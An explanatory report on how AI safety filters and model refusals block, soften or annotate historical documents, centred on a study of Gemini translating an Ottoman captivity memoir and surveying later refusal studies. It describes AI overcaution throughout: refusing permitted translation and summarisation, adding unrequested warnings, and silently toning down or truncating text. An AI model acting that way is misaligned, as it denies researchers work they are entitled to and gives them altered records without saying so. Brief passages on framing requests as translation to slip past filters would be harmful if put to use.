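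The sexually explicit flags correspond to the part in which Osman grows close to an Austrian noblewoman after her husband's death. Sentences flagged for harassment, alone or with hate speech, occur throughout the manuscript and make up half of all the Ottoman blocks. Tekgürler thinks this fits the story, in which Osman is a captive almost from start to finish. Words like "infidel" may have contributed too, although the study doesn't test individual words.

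Someone reading only Gemini's translation would therefore miss parts of the capture, the escape and the intimate relationships. Those relationships are a large part of what Casale finds so unusual about the book. Because the gaps are not random, the remaining sentences do not give a fair picture of the memoir as a whole.

### The blacksmith's workshop

In one blocked sentence, a captor beats Osman and sends him to a blacksmith's workshop, where he is shackled before going to the fortress jail. It is the only sentence in either language flagged in all four categories. The filter gave it a severity score of 0.637 for sexually explicit content, a medium level, although nothing sexual happens in it.

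Tekgürler attributes the sexual flag to the word *kerhâne*. In Ottoman Turkish it generally meant a place of work, and Osman's phrase *temürcü kerhânesi* means a blacksmith's workshop. In modern Turkish the word means only a brothel. With the filters off, Gemini correctly translated the phrase as "forge". The model evidently used the surrounding words to find the right meaning, while the filter apparently reacted to the word's modern sense.

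This explanation is plausible, but Tekgürler did not test it by replacing the word and scoring the sentence again. It also assumes that the filter scored the Ottoman original, which is likely because, according to Google's July 2024 guide, the default settings covered prompts as well as answers. Gemini may instead have written "brothel" in its English answer, causing the filter to block that. Nobody can check, because Google does not return blocked answers. An online dictionary entry, *"كارخانه" meaning in Ottoman Turkish*, also lists the modern meaning, "brothel", as a colloquial sense in Ottoman, so even a filter designed for Ottoman would have needed the context.

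The German results fit Tekgürler's explanation. None of the German sentences had all four flags, and a translator writing about a blacksmith in German would have had no reason to use a word that also means brothel.

Correcting the mistake might not have prevented the block, because the sentence would still have had flags for harassment, hate speech and dangerous content, and one flag is enough. The example is good evidence that a filter can misread an old word, but it doesn't show how many passages are missing for that reason.

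### The reported assault

In another blocked sentence, Osman confronts a man about the rape of a young woman, who now fears that she is pregnant. The filter gave it a high severity score, 0.867, for sexually explicit content and also flagged it for harassment and dangerous content. Tekgürler objects that a report of sexual assault is not sexually explicit content. But Google's category covered any reference to sexual acts, which would include an accusation of rape. The filter arguably applied its rule correctly, and the rule had no exception for reports of a crime.

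The sentence matters to the plot as well as to the history of captive women. Casale describes an episode in which the steward of the Viennese household rapes a young servant, who confides in Osman. Osman then uses what he knows to gain leverage over the steward and prepare his escape. The sentence probably refers to the same episode. If so, a reader of the machine translation would lose evidence of the crime and part of the explanation for how Osman escaped.

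The adjustable settings did not control every block, since a separate protection tied to a minor's age stayed on when Tekgürler turned them off.

### The killings

In Tekgürler's remaining example, soldiers rob and kill Muslims after a Habsburg victory. Their officers try to stop them, and some shoot a few of their own men, but the rest carry on. Osman tells this from the victims' side. The filter flagged the sentence for harassment and hate speech, with low severity scores of 0.282 and 0.357. However, it assigned each label a probability above 60%, and a high enough probability could trigger a block by itself.

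The filter thus removed a sentence that it had rated as low in harm. A setting that blocks only high scores might have let it through, though the published figures aren't detailed enough to be sure. As Tekgürler argues, blocking accounts like this one further silences the victims. Historians of the war also lose evidence that some Austrian officers were prepared to kill their own soldiers to stop the murders.

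### Settings and limits

The 23% depends heavily on the filter's threshold in 2024. According to Google's July 2024 guide, the default was to block anything with a medium or higher probability of harm. The paper's sample of scores fits a medium threshold. The filter blocked a sentence for sexual content with medium probability and high severity, but not for the other three categories, where severity was low.

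Google changed the default soon afterwards. According to a copy of its documentation on the documentation platform Apidog, the default was "Block none" from the second version of Gemini 1.5 Pro onwards. Google's later documentation also gives "Block none" for newer stable models. The second version came out on 24 September 2024. The conference abstract, which contains the full table of blocked sentences, cites web pages that Tekgürler last visited in August, so the measurements almost certainly come from the first version. A similar run on the default settings a few months later might have lost far fewer sentences.

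Nobody can repeat the experiment exactly, because Google retired both versions of the model in 2025. The study is still a useful measurement of what a filter can do to a historical text at a medium threshold. It can't predict the block rate of Microsoft's filters, which also use a medium threshold but are different classifiers.

The analysis also concentrates on the sentences that the filter blocked. Tekgürler's examples illustrate problems well, but they can't show what share of the memoir's violence went missing or how many harmless sentences the filter blocked by mistake. To measure both, someone would have to label all 755 Ottoman sentences by subject and check which ones the filter blocked.

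The study also can't show how sending one sentence at a time, without the surrounding context, affected the block rate. It covers translation from clean printed editions rather than transcription from images of the manuscript.

One book is also a weak basis for estimating losses elsewhere. In the pilot, the share of untranslated sentences ranged from 6.5% for the novel to 13.7% for the memoir, with the same model and settings. Parish registers would probably lose less than Osman's memoir did, and war crimes testimony might lose more.

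## Why filters misjudge old language

Engineers train a content filter on a large number of texts that people or other models have labelled as harmful or harmless, adjusting the filter until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. Most of the examples researchers use come from the recent web, especially comments and social media posts. A memoir of 1724 or a newspaper of 1889 differs from these in vocabulary, spelling and purpose, and each difference can cause errors.

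Companies publish little about how they train their filters, so outsiders can rarely trace a wrong block to its cause. The evidence on why filters make mistakes comes mostly from open classifiers, language models that researchers asked to spot hate speech, and moderation services sold to websites for checking users' comments. These systems do similar work to the filters on hosted models but may not be the same classifiers.

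### Words that changed their meaning

If a word appears mostly in insults in the training examples, the classifier learns to give a higher score to any text that contains it. This works for recent comments but fails when an older writer used the word in another sense. For example, Osman Agha's word for a blacksmith's workshop now means a brothel.

Lists of banned words are especially prone to this error because they ignore context. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) found many instances of "bitch", a word on the commonly used lists, in one collection of historical newspapers, and every one referred to a female dog or another animal. A neural classifier can take account of the surrounding words, which make the meaning clear in a notice about a lost greyhound. But even large language models rely heavily on single words. *Profanity as a cue* (Ye, Song and colleagues)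 found that the models tested did worse both on harmless swearing and on hateful text without any swearing.

Words can also pick up unpleasant associations without becoming insults. Hegde, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *Chronoberg*, traced this in 25,061 English books published between 1750 and 2000. For each fifty-year period, they scored a word by averaging modern ratings of the twenty words used in the most similar contexts, on a scale from −1 (unpleasant) to 1 (pleasant). "Asylum" fell from 0.27 in the first period to −0.65 in the last, and "germs", which once meant seeds or origins, fell from 0.15 to −0.61. The early scores are only approximate because the ratings are modern. Still, a classifier that has learned the modern associations of "asylum" may well misjudge the annual report of an asylum for orphans.

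Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, a lexicon of English words that became slurs, warn that language models tend to treat words that are offensive today as if they had always been derogatory. They cite earlier research for this and did not measure it themselves, but they designed their method around it. At one stage they hid each word from the model and showed it only the dictionary definitions. Later they asked two Gemini 3 models to pick out the offensive words, first as an early twentieth-century linguist and then as a modern one. The lists of changed words from two runs of the same model overlapped by only about 20% on average, so a single answer from these models about what was offensive in 1910 is unreliable.

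Word meanings can shift enough to matter within a few years. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested twenty systems on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's score for identifying hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60 over that period, on a scale where 1 means no misses or false alarms. The score for Perspective, a comment-scoring service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, varied between 0.35 and 0.51 without a clear trend. The researchers suspect that the systems relied on older senses of words, such as "gammon" for ham, and so missed the word's new use as a political insult. Archives pose the reverse problem, in which the classifier applies a newer sense to older text. The topics of the posts also changed, and the study doesn't separate the effect of changing topics from that of changing meanings, but both can change far more over two centuries.

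### Quoting an insult and meaning it

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who calls a neighbour a thief uses the word "thief", while the clerk who records the accusation in a slander case mentions it. Testimony, news reports and court files are full of insults and threats that the writer only mentions.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues tested whether language models could tell use from mention (*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, 2024). They used counterspeech, in which people repeat a hateful or false claim in order to rebut it. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. GPT-3.5 did so in only 7% and 8% of cases, but it made the opposite mistake more often, taking 20% of the real hate speech and half of the real misinformation for mention.

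The confusion carried over into the detection of harmful content. Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20% of the replies to hate speech and missed 37% of the hate speech itself. GPT-4 flagged about 9% of the replies as hateful. Across both topics, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies in which it had mistaken mention for use, compared with 4.5% of those where it had correctly identified a mention. This gap is consistent with the first mistake leading to the second, though some of the replies may have been harder to classify on both tasks.

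GPT-4 flagged replies to hate speech more often when they contained quotation marks, even though the marks show that the words are someone else's. It flagged 29% of the replies with quotation marks and 7% of those without, but the 29% is only two replies out of seven, which is far too few to rely on. The pattern was similar for misinformation, where GPT-4 flagged 25% of the quoting replies and 10% of the others. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people quote word for word when the language is especially severe. If so, the errors would come from the harsher content rather than the quotation marks, and historical testimony that reports abuse verbatim would have the same problem.

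When the researchers explained the distinction to GPT-4, gave it examples and asked it to reason step by step, the share of replies to hate speech that it wrongly flagged fell from 8.9% to 1.6%. It caught 78% of the real hate speech, down from 80%. GPT-4 is long out of date, and current models probably do better without such help. But a library can't rewrite the instructions of a company's filter, and the filter is often a much smaller program than the language model because it has to score every request quickly and cheaply.

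The study didn't cover translation, and Tekgürler calls it debatable whether translating a harmful sentence counts as mentioning it. Transcription is more clearly mention, because it reproduces the words exactly, as a quotation does. A translator has to choose new words, so translating a threat produces a threatening English sentence that nobody had written before. Even so, the translator isn't threatening anyone. In both tasks, the statement remains that of the document's author or of someone the author quotes, so a filter should treat both as mention.

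The instruction "translate this sentence" works like quotation marks, but it appears in the request, and the answer may consist only of a threat. A filter that scores the answer alone cannot distinguish a translated threat from an original one. A request for translation can also be a pretext. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own remedy, since people could get hateful content past it by presenting it as counterspeech.

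### Archaic style and OCR errors

Arnett and colleagues took an open classifier trained on modern web text to detect toxic comments and ran it on a collection of mostly eighteenth- and nineteenth-century texts. Several passages that the researchers considered acceptable scored close to the maximum of 1.

| Passage | Score | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Biblical rules on food and tithes | 0.99 | Archaic grammar, or single words |
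| Newspaper report of a man cutting his mother's throat | 0.99 | Violent vocabulary |
| French inscriptions on church bells of 1740 and 1753 | 0.97 | Capital letters, garbled accents, French |

The researchers suggest that the archaic language caused the high score for the Bible passage. That is plausible, but the passage also contains the line "Thou shalt not seethe a kid in his mother's milk", and in the web comments used to train the classifier, "kid" usually means a child. The word's changed meaning may therefore have contributed to the score, but nobody tested this by rewriting the verse in modern English. The results for the bell inscriptions are just as hard to interpret, because the inscriptions combine French text, capital letters and garbled characters.

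The murder report, by contrast, is violent, and a filter for violent content would correctly flag it. Its score is wrong only because this classifier is meant to detect abusive comments, and the journalist was reporting a crime. Arnett and colleagues also point to harmless uses of "army" and of "fear, hate and strike" in a newspaper page about railway discipline and the census, although they give no score for that page.

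All of these passages come from the highest-scoring texts, so they show that such errors happen but not how often. The scores come from a single open classifier, which may perform much worse than a commercial filter.

A later test suggests that old language need not be a serious obstacle. In *Prompting Across Time*, Hoeken, Spliethoff and colleagues (2026) asked language models to identify invective in Early Modern English (roughly 1500 to 1700). The models did better on this task than on a modern hate-speech benchmark. The researchers attribute this to clearer boundaries between the categories in their historical corpus, so it doesn't mean that old insults are easier to recognise in general. Results also varied with the wording of the instructions, and smaller models trained specifically for the task did better. Still, the result is encouraging for archives, because unfamiliar spelling and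 grammar didn't prevent good performance. Poor results on old text may have more to do with a classifier's training than with the language itself.

OCR can add errors. Printers before about 1800 used a long form of the letter s that looks much like an f, and OCR software often confuses the two, so a sentence about an infant sucking can end up containing an obscenity. A misread letter can also hide a slur from the filter. There is little direct evidence of how much these errors affect filters. Arnett and colleagues cite *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents* (2023) for the claim that OCR errors make toxicity classification less accurate, but that study is about word associations in colonial Caribbean newspapers, so it is weak support. The problem should be smaller where a model reads the page image directly and produces cleaner text than older OCR did.

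### Passages without their surroundings

Tekgürler's script sent Gemini one sentence of Osman's memoir at a time, so the filter didn't have the surrounding text that shows a historian who is speaking and what has just happened. In the accusation of rape, for example, Osman addresses the man as "you". On its own, the sentence could be a message to anyone, which may be why the filter flagged it for harassment.

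People also misjudge passages they see out of context. To set a standard for judging language models, Arnett and colleagues had human annotators grade a few extracts from old American newspapers. In one extract, a woman describes giving medicinal tea and pills to another woman, Mary. Later, members of the household hear a noise like a cat and find a child lying in the yard. The annotators gave the extract a low score for violence because it "depicts a child dying", and they described its tone as literary. But the extract doesn't say that the child died, and its careful statements about who was present at each moment make it read much more like a witness's testimony than like fiction. With the headline or the preceding paragraph, the annotators could probably have settled both points.

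Indirect evidence suggests that clues in the surrounding text help a classifier. Gligorić and colleagues found fewer errors in replies to misinformation when the replies used words like "fake", "lies" and "misleading", which make the writer's disapproval obvious. Even complete archival records often lack such clues. A clerk who recorded an insult in a defamation case had no reason to condemn it.

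Sending longer passages doesn't always prevent a block. The newspaper page on railway discipline and the census was fairly long and covered several subjects, but a few words in it apparently triggered the classifier. A block on a longer passage also removes more text. Resending the memoir's blocked sentences with the sentences around them would show whether the added context is worth that risk, and the test would be cheap to run on a current model.

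### Errors that affect some groups more

Groups that are frequent targets of hate speech appear in many of the hateful examples that classifiers learn from. Unless the training data also contain enough ordinary sentences about these groups, classifiers learn to treat a group's name itself as a sign of hate speech.

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services, from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Jigsaw. Outsiders can't inspect these systems, so the researchers sent them more than five million queries based on four datasets and compared the answers with the correct labels. The services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. They wrongly flagged counterspeech, slurs that a group had reclaimed, and content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly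 better than the others.

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, audited five services with seven datasets, including two that they built from films and television shows. They considered only texts that a service should have let through. For each of nine groups, they divided the service's error rate on texts about that group by its error rate on the whole dataset. A service that wrongly flags 5% of all acceptable texts and 10% of those about disabled people has a ratio of 2. Ratios were generally above 1 for every group except straight people and Christians. The groups with ratios above 1 included men and white people, so the problem isn't confined to minorities.

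The type of error also varied by group. The services tended to flag text about disability as self-harm, and text about non-Christian religions as hateful or violent. They were more likely to flag text about both straight and LGBT people as inappropriately sexual. The same filter could therefore flag a hospital's patient files as self-harm and a synagogue's minute books as hateful or violent.

Gligorić and colleagues measured how often language models mislabelled rebuttals of hate speech as hateful, for each group the original hate speech had targeted.

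| Group targeted | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Jewish people | 14.2% | 12.2% |
| People of colour | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Muslims | 6.8% | 4.8% |
| LGBT+ people | 6.8% | 2.2% |
| Disabled people | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Women | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Migrants | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The newer model made fewer errors for most groups, but the ranking of groups by error rate hardly changed. Replies defending Jewish people were still about ten times as likely to be labelled hateful as replies defending women.

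The choice of filter also matters. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied several filters to web pages that mentioned people listed in Wikidata, a public database. One list of banned words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Perspective removed 0.13% and 0.11%, so the gap almost disappeared. Hartmann and colleagues describe an earlier set of tests, HateCheck, which found occasional errors in Perspective but no systematic bias against particular groups.

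Together, these audits give good reason to expect larger losses from the archives of some minorities. Such archives constantly name the group, often using names that have since become offensive. An African American newspaper of the 1920s would have used "Negro" and "colored" as ordinary, respectful terms, so a filter could flag its text both for mentioning the group and for the word's modern connotation.

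None of the audits used historical documents, so they don't prove that this happens. Most of their material was modern posts, comments and summaries, and the moderation services they tested may differ from the filters on hosted models. The rates in the table come from replies to hate speech, which are much more likely to contain hateful phrases than a community newspaper's reports of weddings and church meetings. A direct test would compare how many harmless articles the same filter blocks in a Black newspaper and a white newspaper from the same town and decade.

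### Accurate flags that still block the wrong text

Some historical passages are hateful by any standard. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (2026), which describes a large dataset of historical newspapers, warns users that some of the material may contain racism, sexism and colonial attitudes. Franzese and colleagues argue that, because of editorial restraint, overtly offensive language in old American newspapers appeared mostly in rare direct quotations. One exception is a political column from about 1889, among the extracts graded by Arnett and colleagues' annotators. It discusses John Langston, a Black candidate who was contesting the result of a congressional election in Virginia. The columnist uses a racial slur in his own voice and declares it "very safe to say" that Langston will not get the seat.

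The annotators gave the column the highest score for racial bias because it discusses systems that would keep a Black candidate out of office. That is a poor reason, since discussing discrimination isn't itself racist. The columnist's mocking tone is a better one, and a filter that flagged the column as hate speech would arguably be correct. But a historian of the election needs to know what newspapers said about Langston, who did take the seat in September 1890, and blocking the column would remove evidence of the racism he faced.

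In a case like this, the filter classifies the passage correctly, and the company's policy is to block such content whatever the customer wants it for. Better training could stop a filter from misreading Osman's blacksmith as a brothel keeper, but it wouldn't unblock the column about Langston. A more accurate filter might even block more passages of this kind, since it would miss fewer of them. Only a change in the rule, or in how the company applies it to archival work, would let them through. The accusation of rape in Osman's memoir probably belongs in this category too, since the rule itself was so broad.

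Companies can argue for applying the rule to old texts because a fluent English translation of an antisemitic pamphlet from 1890 is as useful to a propagandist today as a new pamphlet. This argument is stronger for translation than for transcription, which mostly lets people search text they can already read on the scanned page.

Blocking is most justified when it protects children. Osman's memoir includes a sexualised description of a fifteen-year-old girl, which Gemini left untranslated even with the adjustable filters off. When Tekgürler changed the age to twenty, Gemini translated it. A company has good legal and moral reasons not to produce sexualised descriptions of children, whatever the date of the text. But Gemini also failed to translate a test sentence in which a fifteen-year-old girl says she was sexually assaulted. The protection evidently reacted to the combination of a child's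 age and a sexual subject, so it treated a victim's statement, which courts and historians need, like a sexualised description of a child.

Filters also miss much of what they are meant to catch. Hegde and colleagues report that modern hate-speech detectors often fail to recognise discriminatory language in historical texts, and all five services that Hartmann and colleagues audited let through too much implied hate speech. A filter might therefore pass a polite Victorian essay arguing that colonised peoples were inferior, but block the testimony of someone whom colonial soldiers had beaten and insulted.

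## Refusals and softened wording in other material and newer models

Google has retired the model that left 23% of Osman Agha's sentences untranslated, and nobody seems to have published a similar count for a model in use in late 2026. The best substitutes are tests on material that resembles archival records in some respects, such as interviews with men who survived shootings, criminal rulings, encyclopedia articles and puzzles written to look like old papers. The share of requests that failed in these tests ranged from zero to more than 97%. Much of that range comes from differences between models, so an archive can't rely on a typical rate from the literature.

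### Testimony about violence

In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues asked language models to list the themes in interviews with 21 Black men treated for violent injuries at a trauma centre in the Washington, DC area. The interviews date from 2013 to 2015 and average about 11,500 words. Most requests contained only about a paragraph of an interview.

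The researchers used two small open-weight models from Meta, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. These have one billion and eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), whereas large commercial models have more than 100 billion. The team ran both Llama models on university servers to protect the men's privacy. No company filter was involved, so these were all model refusals rather than provider blocks.

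Across 118 runs with different prompts and ways of dividing the interviews, the models refused 44% of requests on average. The rate varied widely, apparently from run to run, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Many prompts told the models that they were anthropologists studying the experiences of gun violence survivors, but they often refused anyway.

The most common reason in the refusals was that the men's accounts of the shootings were too graphic. Some replies were refusals to discuss content that "promotes or glorifies violence", although a victim's account of his injuries does neither. The models almost always refused text containing a racial slur that the men used without hostility. Zhu and colleagues sorted the reasons by keyword, which makes some of the smaller categories unreliable. For example, they counted any refusal containing the word "individual" or "personal"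 as a privacy concern.

The models also often refused passages about race and sexual activity, which were central to the original study. For some of the men, up to 65% of the account went unused. Even so, each model's best run produced labels matching all 11 themes that human coders had found, and runs with more refusals didn't match noticeably fewer themes. This is partly because the same themes came up in many passages, and partly because the two best runs generated about 3,000 and 7,000 different labels, which made some matches likely. A list of subjects can therefore look complete even if the model has skipped a large part of the testimony.

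These interviews closely resemble many archival records. Witnesses in court files and oral history collections also describe their injuries in the first person, repeat insults and speak in dialect. As with the interviews, researchers often want to read these accounts because of the violence they describe.

The 44% figure doesn't apply to archives, though. The models are small and date from 2024, and the men spoke modern English. Listing the themes of a passage also requires a model to comment on it, which may cause more refusals than copying or translating it would.

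Research on criminal rulings gives some support to that last point. Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use locally run models to draft translations and summaries, but the models sometimes refuse passages about violent or sexual crimes. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) measures the problem using 100 of the most severe passages from the court's published rulings. Sexual content or minors were the subject of 89 passages, and physical violence was the subject of the other 11. The researchers prepared each passage in German, French, Italian and English, then sent 15,600 requests to each of five open-weight models.

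| Model | Refused to summarise | Refused to translate | Added a warning to summary | Added a warning to translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, refused about twice as many summaries as translations, while the difference for Llama was small. Refusal rates would be much lower across the court's whole output, because the researchers chose these passages from more than 15,000 documents, most of which contain nothing sensitive.

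The problem extends beyond the five models in the table. Most mainstream models refused to translate some of the passages for the test itself, so the researchers used Grok 4.3, a model with deliberately weak safeguards.

A model could also translate a passage into one language but fail to translate it into another. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French but only 1.9% of those into German. Both of the models with frequent refusals refused more when the instruction was in the language of the passage than when it was in the target language. About a quarter of the variation was random, so the same request sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded. An archive with multilingual holdings would therefore need to test each pair of languages more than once.

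Gemma almost never refused, but it added a warning to more than a quarter of its translations. In one example, it began a summary with its own comment on the ruling, calling the events "a horrific act of sexual abuse". If a script saves the whole reply, such comments become part of the historical text. A historian studying how judges in the 1880s wrote about sexual crime might then count words that no judge had used.

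Losses can also be tiny. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports only ten blocks by the translator's safety filter during the translation of 17,495 sentences from that dialect into standard American English, mostly for sexual content about minors or violent insults. Dialect alone evidently does not necessarily cause many blocks, although a different system might treat the same sentences differently.

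### From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5

Repeating a text word for word is closer to transcription than summarising is. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* describes a test in which researchers told models every two weeks to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia articles on social issues. Between July and September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2%.

Most of this apparent improvement comes from fewer refusals over article length. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited length, compared with 5% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the rates are almost the same, roughly 1.2% for GPT-4.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5. The reasons models give are unreliable, so some of the length refusals may have had other causes. Still, the figures are weak evidence that GPT-5 was more willing to reproduce violent or offensive text.

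The rates also cover only explicit refusals. Newer models, especially GPT-5, sometimes gave a summary instead of the text, left out parts of it, or stopped partway and asked whether to continue. OpenAI has encouraged this shift by training its models to give a safe partial answer rather than refuse. A partial answer may be more useful than a refusal to a person asking a question, but it may be worse for an archive, because a script can recognise a refusal more easily than an incomplete text.

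The researchers also ran the articles through OpenAI's optional scoring service, which flagged 2.4% of them. Violence accounted for 81.5% of the flagged content. Flagged articles included an account of the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter, a description of human rights violations in Turkmenistan and summaries of television police dramas. Peasant rebellions in China were among the most frequently flagged topics. The flags didn't block anything, but a filter that blocked text on the same basis would remove many sober accounts of accidents, crimes and uprisings.

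Refusals also changed without any announcement from OpenAI. In early September 2025, GPT-5 began refusing 20% of the articles about abortion, having previously refused none. One was "History of abortion", which it refused because of "potentially dangerous procedural details". Old medical manuals and inquest records also contain such details. GPT-4.1 began refusing more articles on the subject too. When the researchers repeated the request for "History of abortion" 100 times, GPT-4.1 refused every time. It refused an article on anti-abortion movements 75 times out of 100, although it had not done so in the earlier runs. An archive that tests each page only once could easily miss such refusals.

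Other research on hosted models found very few refusals, but it used an easier task. Yu, Knox and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, asked six models about 400 books. Half of the books had been challenged, meaning that people had tried to have them removed from American schools and libraries. The models refused only 30 of 40,800 requests (0.07%), but they added cautionary language 8 to 15 percentage points more often for the challenged books than for the others. The questions gave only a title and author, and asking a model to discuss a novel is very different from asking it to reproduce the novel's most explicit page.

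In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to perform ordinary tasks on 1,357 machine-written passages that broke OpenAI's rules. On average, 51% of translation requests produced harmful text, which suggests that the models often translated the content instead of refusing. The researchers consider this a safety failure, but for an archive it would usually be the right result. If companies respond by making their models stricter, old propaganda may become harder to translate.

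The other 49% may include toned-down translations and faithful ones that the researchers' classifier misjudged as harmless, as well as refusals. Across all the tasks, Llama 3 produced harmful text least often of the nine models, while Qwen3 had the second-highest rate. This fits the Swiss results, in which Llama refused some passages and Qwen refused none. It also suggests that the firearm study would have found fewer refusals with Qwen.

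### Chat windows and APIs

A historian may try a few difficult pages in a chat window before paying to process a whole collection through an API. The chat window and the API can give different results, even with the same model. In October 2025, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (*Dual Standards*, 2026) entered 100 provocative questions and statements into Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, once through each company's website and once through its API. They then asked several judges which answer in each pair was more restricted.

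| Judge | Gemini: chat stricter | Gemini: API stricter | GPT-5: chat stricter | GPT-5: API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

All the judges found the chat version stricter more often, but they disagreed too widely to give a reliable size for the difference. By the researchers' own ratings, it was only two statements out of 100 for each model, which could easily be chance. The test also used questions and opinions rather than documents. The results give archives a reason to run their trials through the API they intend to use, but not a way to convert rates between the chat version and the API.

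Lipphardt and colleagues had also planned to use Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare how restricted the answers were, but every attempt was blocked on safety grounds. This is more relevant to archives because the task was to label offensive text, much like assigning subject headings to racist newspaper columns. The requests failed even though Google's documentation lists the adjustable filters as off by default for that model, and it isn't clear whether the model itself refused or one of Google's other protections stopped them.

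Running a model locally doesn't necessarily make it answer more openly. *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, an earlier study by the same team (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues), covered 15 models and more than 700,000 replies to sensitive questions. DeepSeek gave evasive or partial answers about 15% more often, in relative terms, when the researchers ran it themselves than when they used the company's API.

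### The puzzles that Claude's filter blocked

The highest block rate of 2026 comes from text with no obvious offensive content. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) tested whether models could discover and solve a problem hidden in a set of documents. A program generated 600 logic puzzles, many of them disguised as letters, receipts, logbook entries and captions on old photographs. In the published example, a caption scratched into the border of a print links a crate mark to someone called Halden, and a water-stained receipt links a tide-table entry to someone called Ansel. The puzzles contain no real historical text.

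Eisner gave them to 25 models and recorded content blocks separately from connection failures. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Blocked by a content filter, of 600 | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 600 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 155 | 445 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 176 | 424 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 206 | 393 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 585 | 14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 550 |

Astra's 50 missing answers came from connection failures. Claude Fable 5.1 did very well on the 14 puzzles that got past the filter, several of which were among the hardest, so difficulty doesn't explain the blocks.

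The trigger is unknown. The best clue is that Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles that set out the problem in formal notation but accepted most of those written as prose, so the form of the request seems to have mattered more than its subject. The filter may have misclassified the puzzles under another of Anthropic's categories, such as cyberattacks or attempts to extract the model's reasoning, but this is a guess. The puzzles with no stated question included an unusual instruction to work out what the record required, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the filter also blocked Fable 5.1 on nearly all the puzzles with a clear question.

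A library asking for a plain transcription of a ship's log might not have this problem. Still, the result is a reason to test more than violent or sexual passages. Archives also hold coded letters, tables of figures and technical notes, and a filter designed to stop hackers could conceivably block some of them.

### Why there is no steady decline

Block rates haven't fallen consistently over time. Google now leaves its adjustable filters off by default, and GPT-5 rarely refused to repeat an encyclopedia article. But several newer Claude models left many more of Eisner's puzzles unanswered than Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 591 of the 600, so even similarly named models from the same company can behave very differently.

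One plausible explanation is that companies have become more relaxed about offensive language while adding filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons. If so, newer models might let through more war memoirs and defamation cases but block more documents that look technical. The evidence is too weak to confirm this because none of these studies gave the same historical passages to successive models. For now, an archive has to test the exact model it plans to use, and test again when the company replaces it.

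### How far paraphrases soften offensive language

Counting refusals understates the problem if a model changes the wording instead of refusing. Ferrara and colleagues, whose experiment with GPT-4o-mini produced so few refusals, had ten linguists rate a sample of 1,250 modern sentences and a paraphrase of each. The linguists used four classes, scored from 1 to 4: formal or polite, informal, derogatory (insulting or demeaning) and taboo (profane or obscene). A shift of −1 means that a paraphrase was one class milder than the original.

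| Class of the original | Average shift | Paraphrases that stayed in the same class |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite | +0.16 | 87.1% |
| Informal | −0.38 | 51.8% |
| Derogatory | −0.87 | 37.9% |
| Taboo | −1.70 | 15.6% |

The strongest language changed most, with about half of the taboo sentences becoming merely informal. Inconsistent ratings could explain some of this, because if a linguist rates a sentence too harshly, its paraphrase will tend to look milder even if the model has changed nothing important. But such errors should move sentences up the scale about as often as down, and a statistical test clearly rejected that balance, so the softening was real.

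In one example, the original sentence addressed a gay man with a slur and asked a crude question about HIV. Two of the three paraphrases replaced the slur with "individual" and the third left it out. One paraphrase still kept the crude sexual wording. All three are complete, fluent sentences, but a search for the slur would find none of them.

Automatic checks are poor at finding such changes. Ferrara and colleagues tested 12 classifiers, including six open-weight language models, on the linguists' sentences. The best scored only 0.53 out of 1 overall, and several of the language models tended to put a paraphrase in the same class as its original. Wuhrmann and colleagues tried to measure sanitised wording in the Swiss rulings, using three other models as judges, but dropped the measure because the models' judgements differed too much. A library therefore can't assume that a second model will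 detect what the first has toned down.

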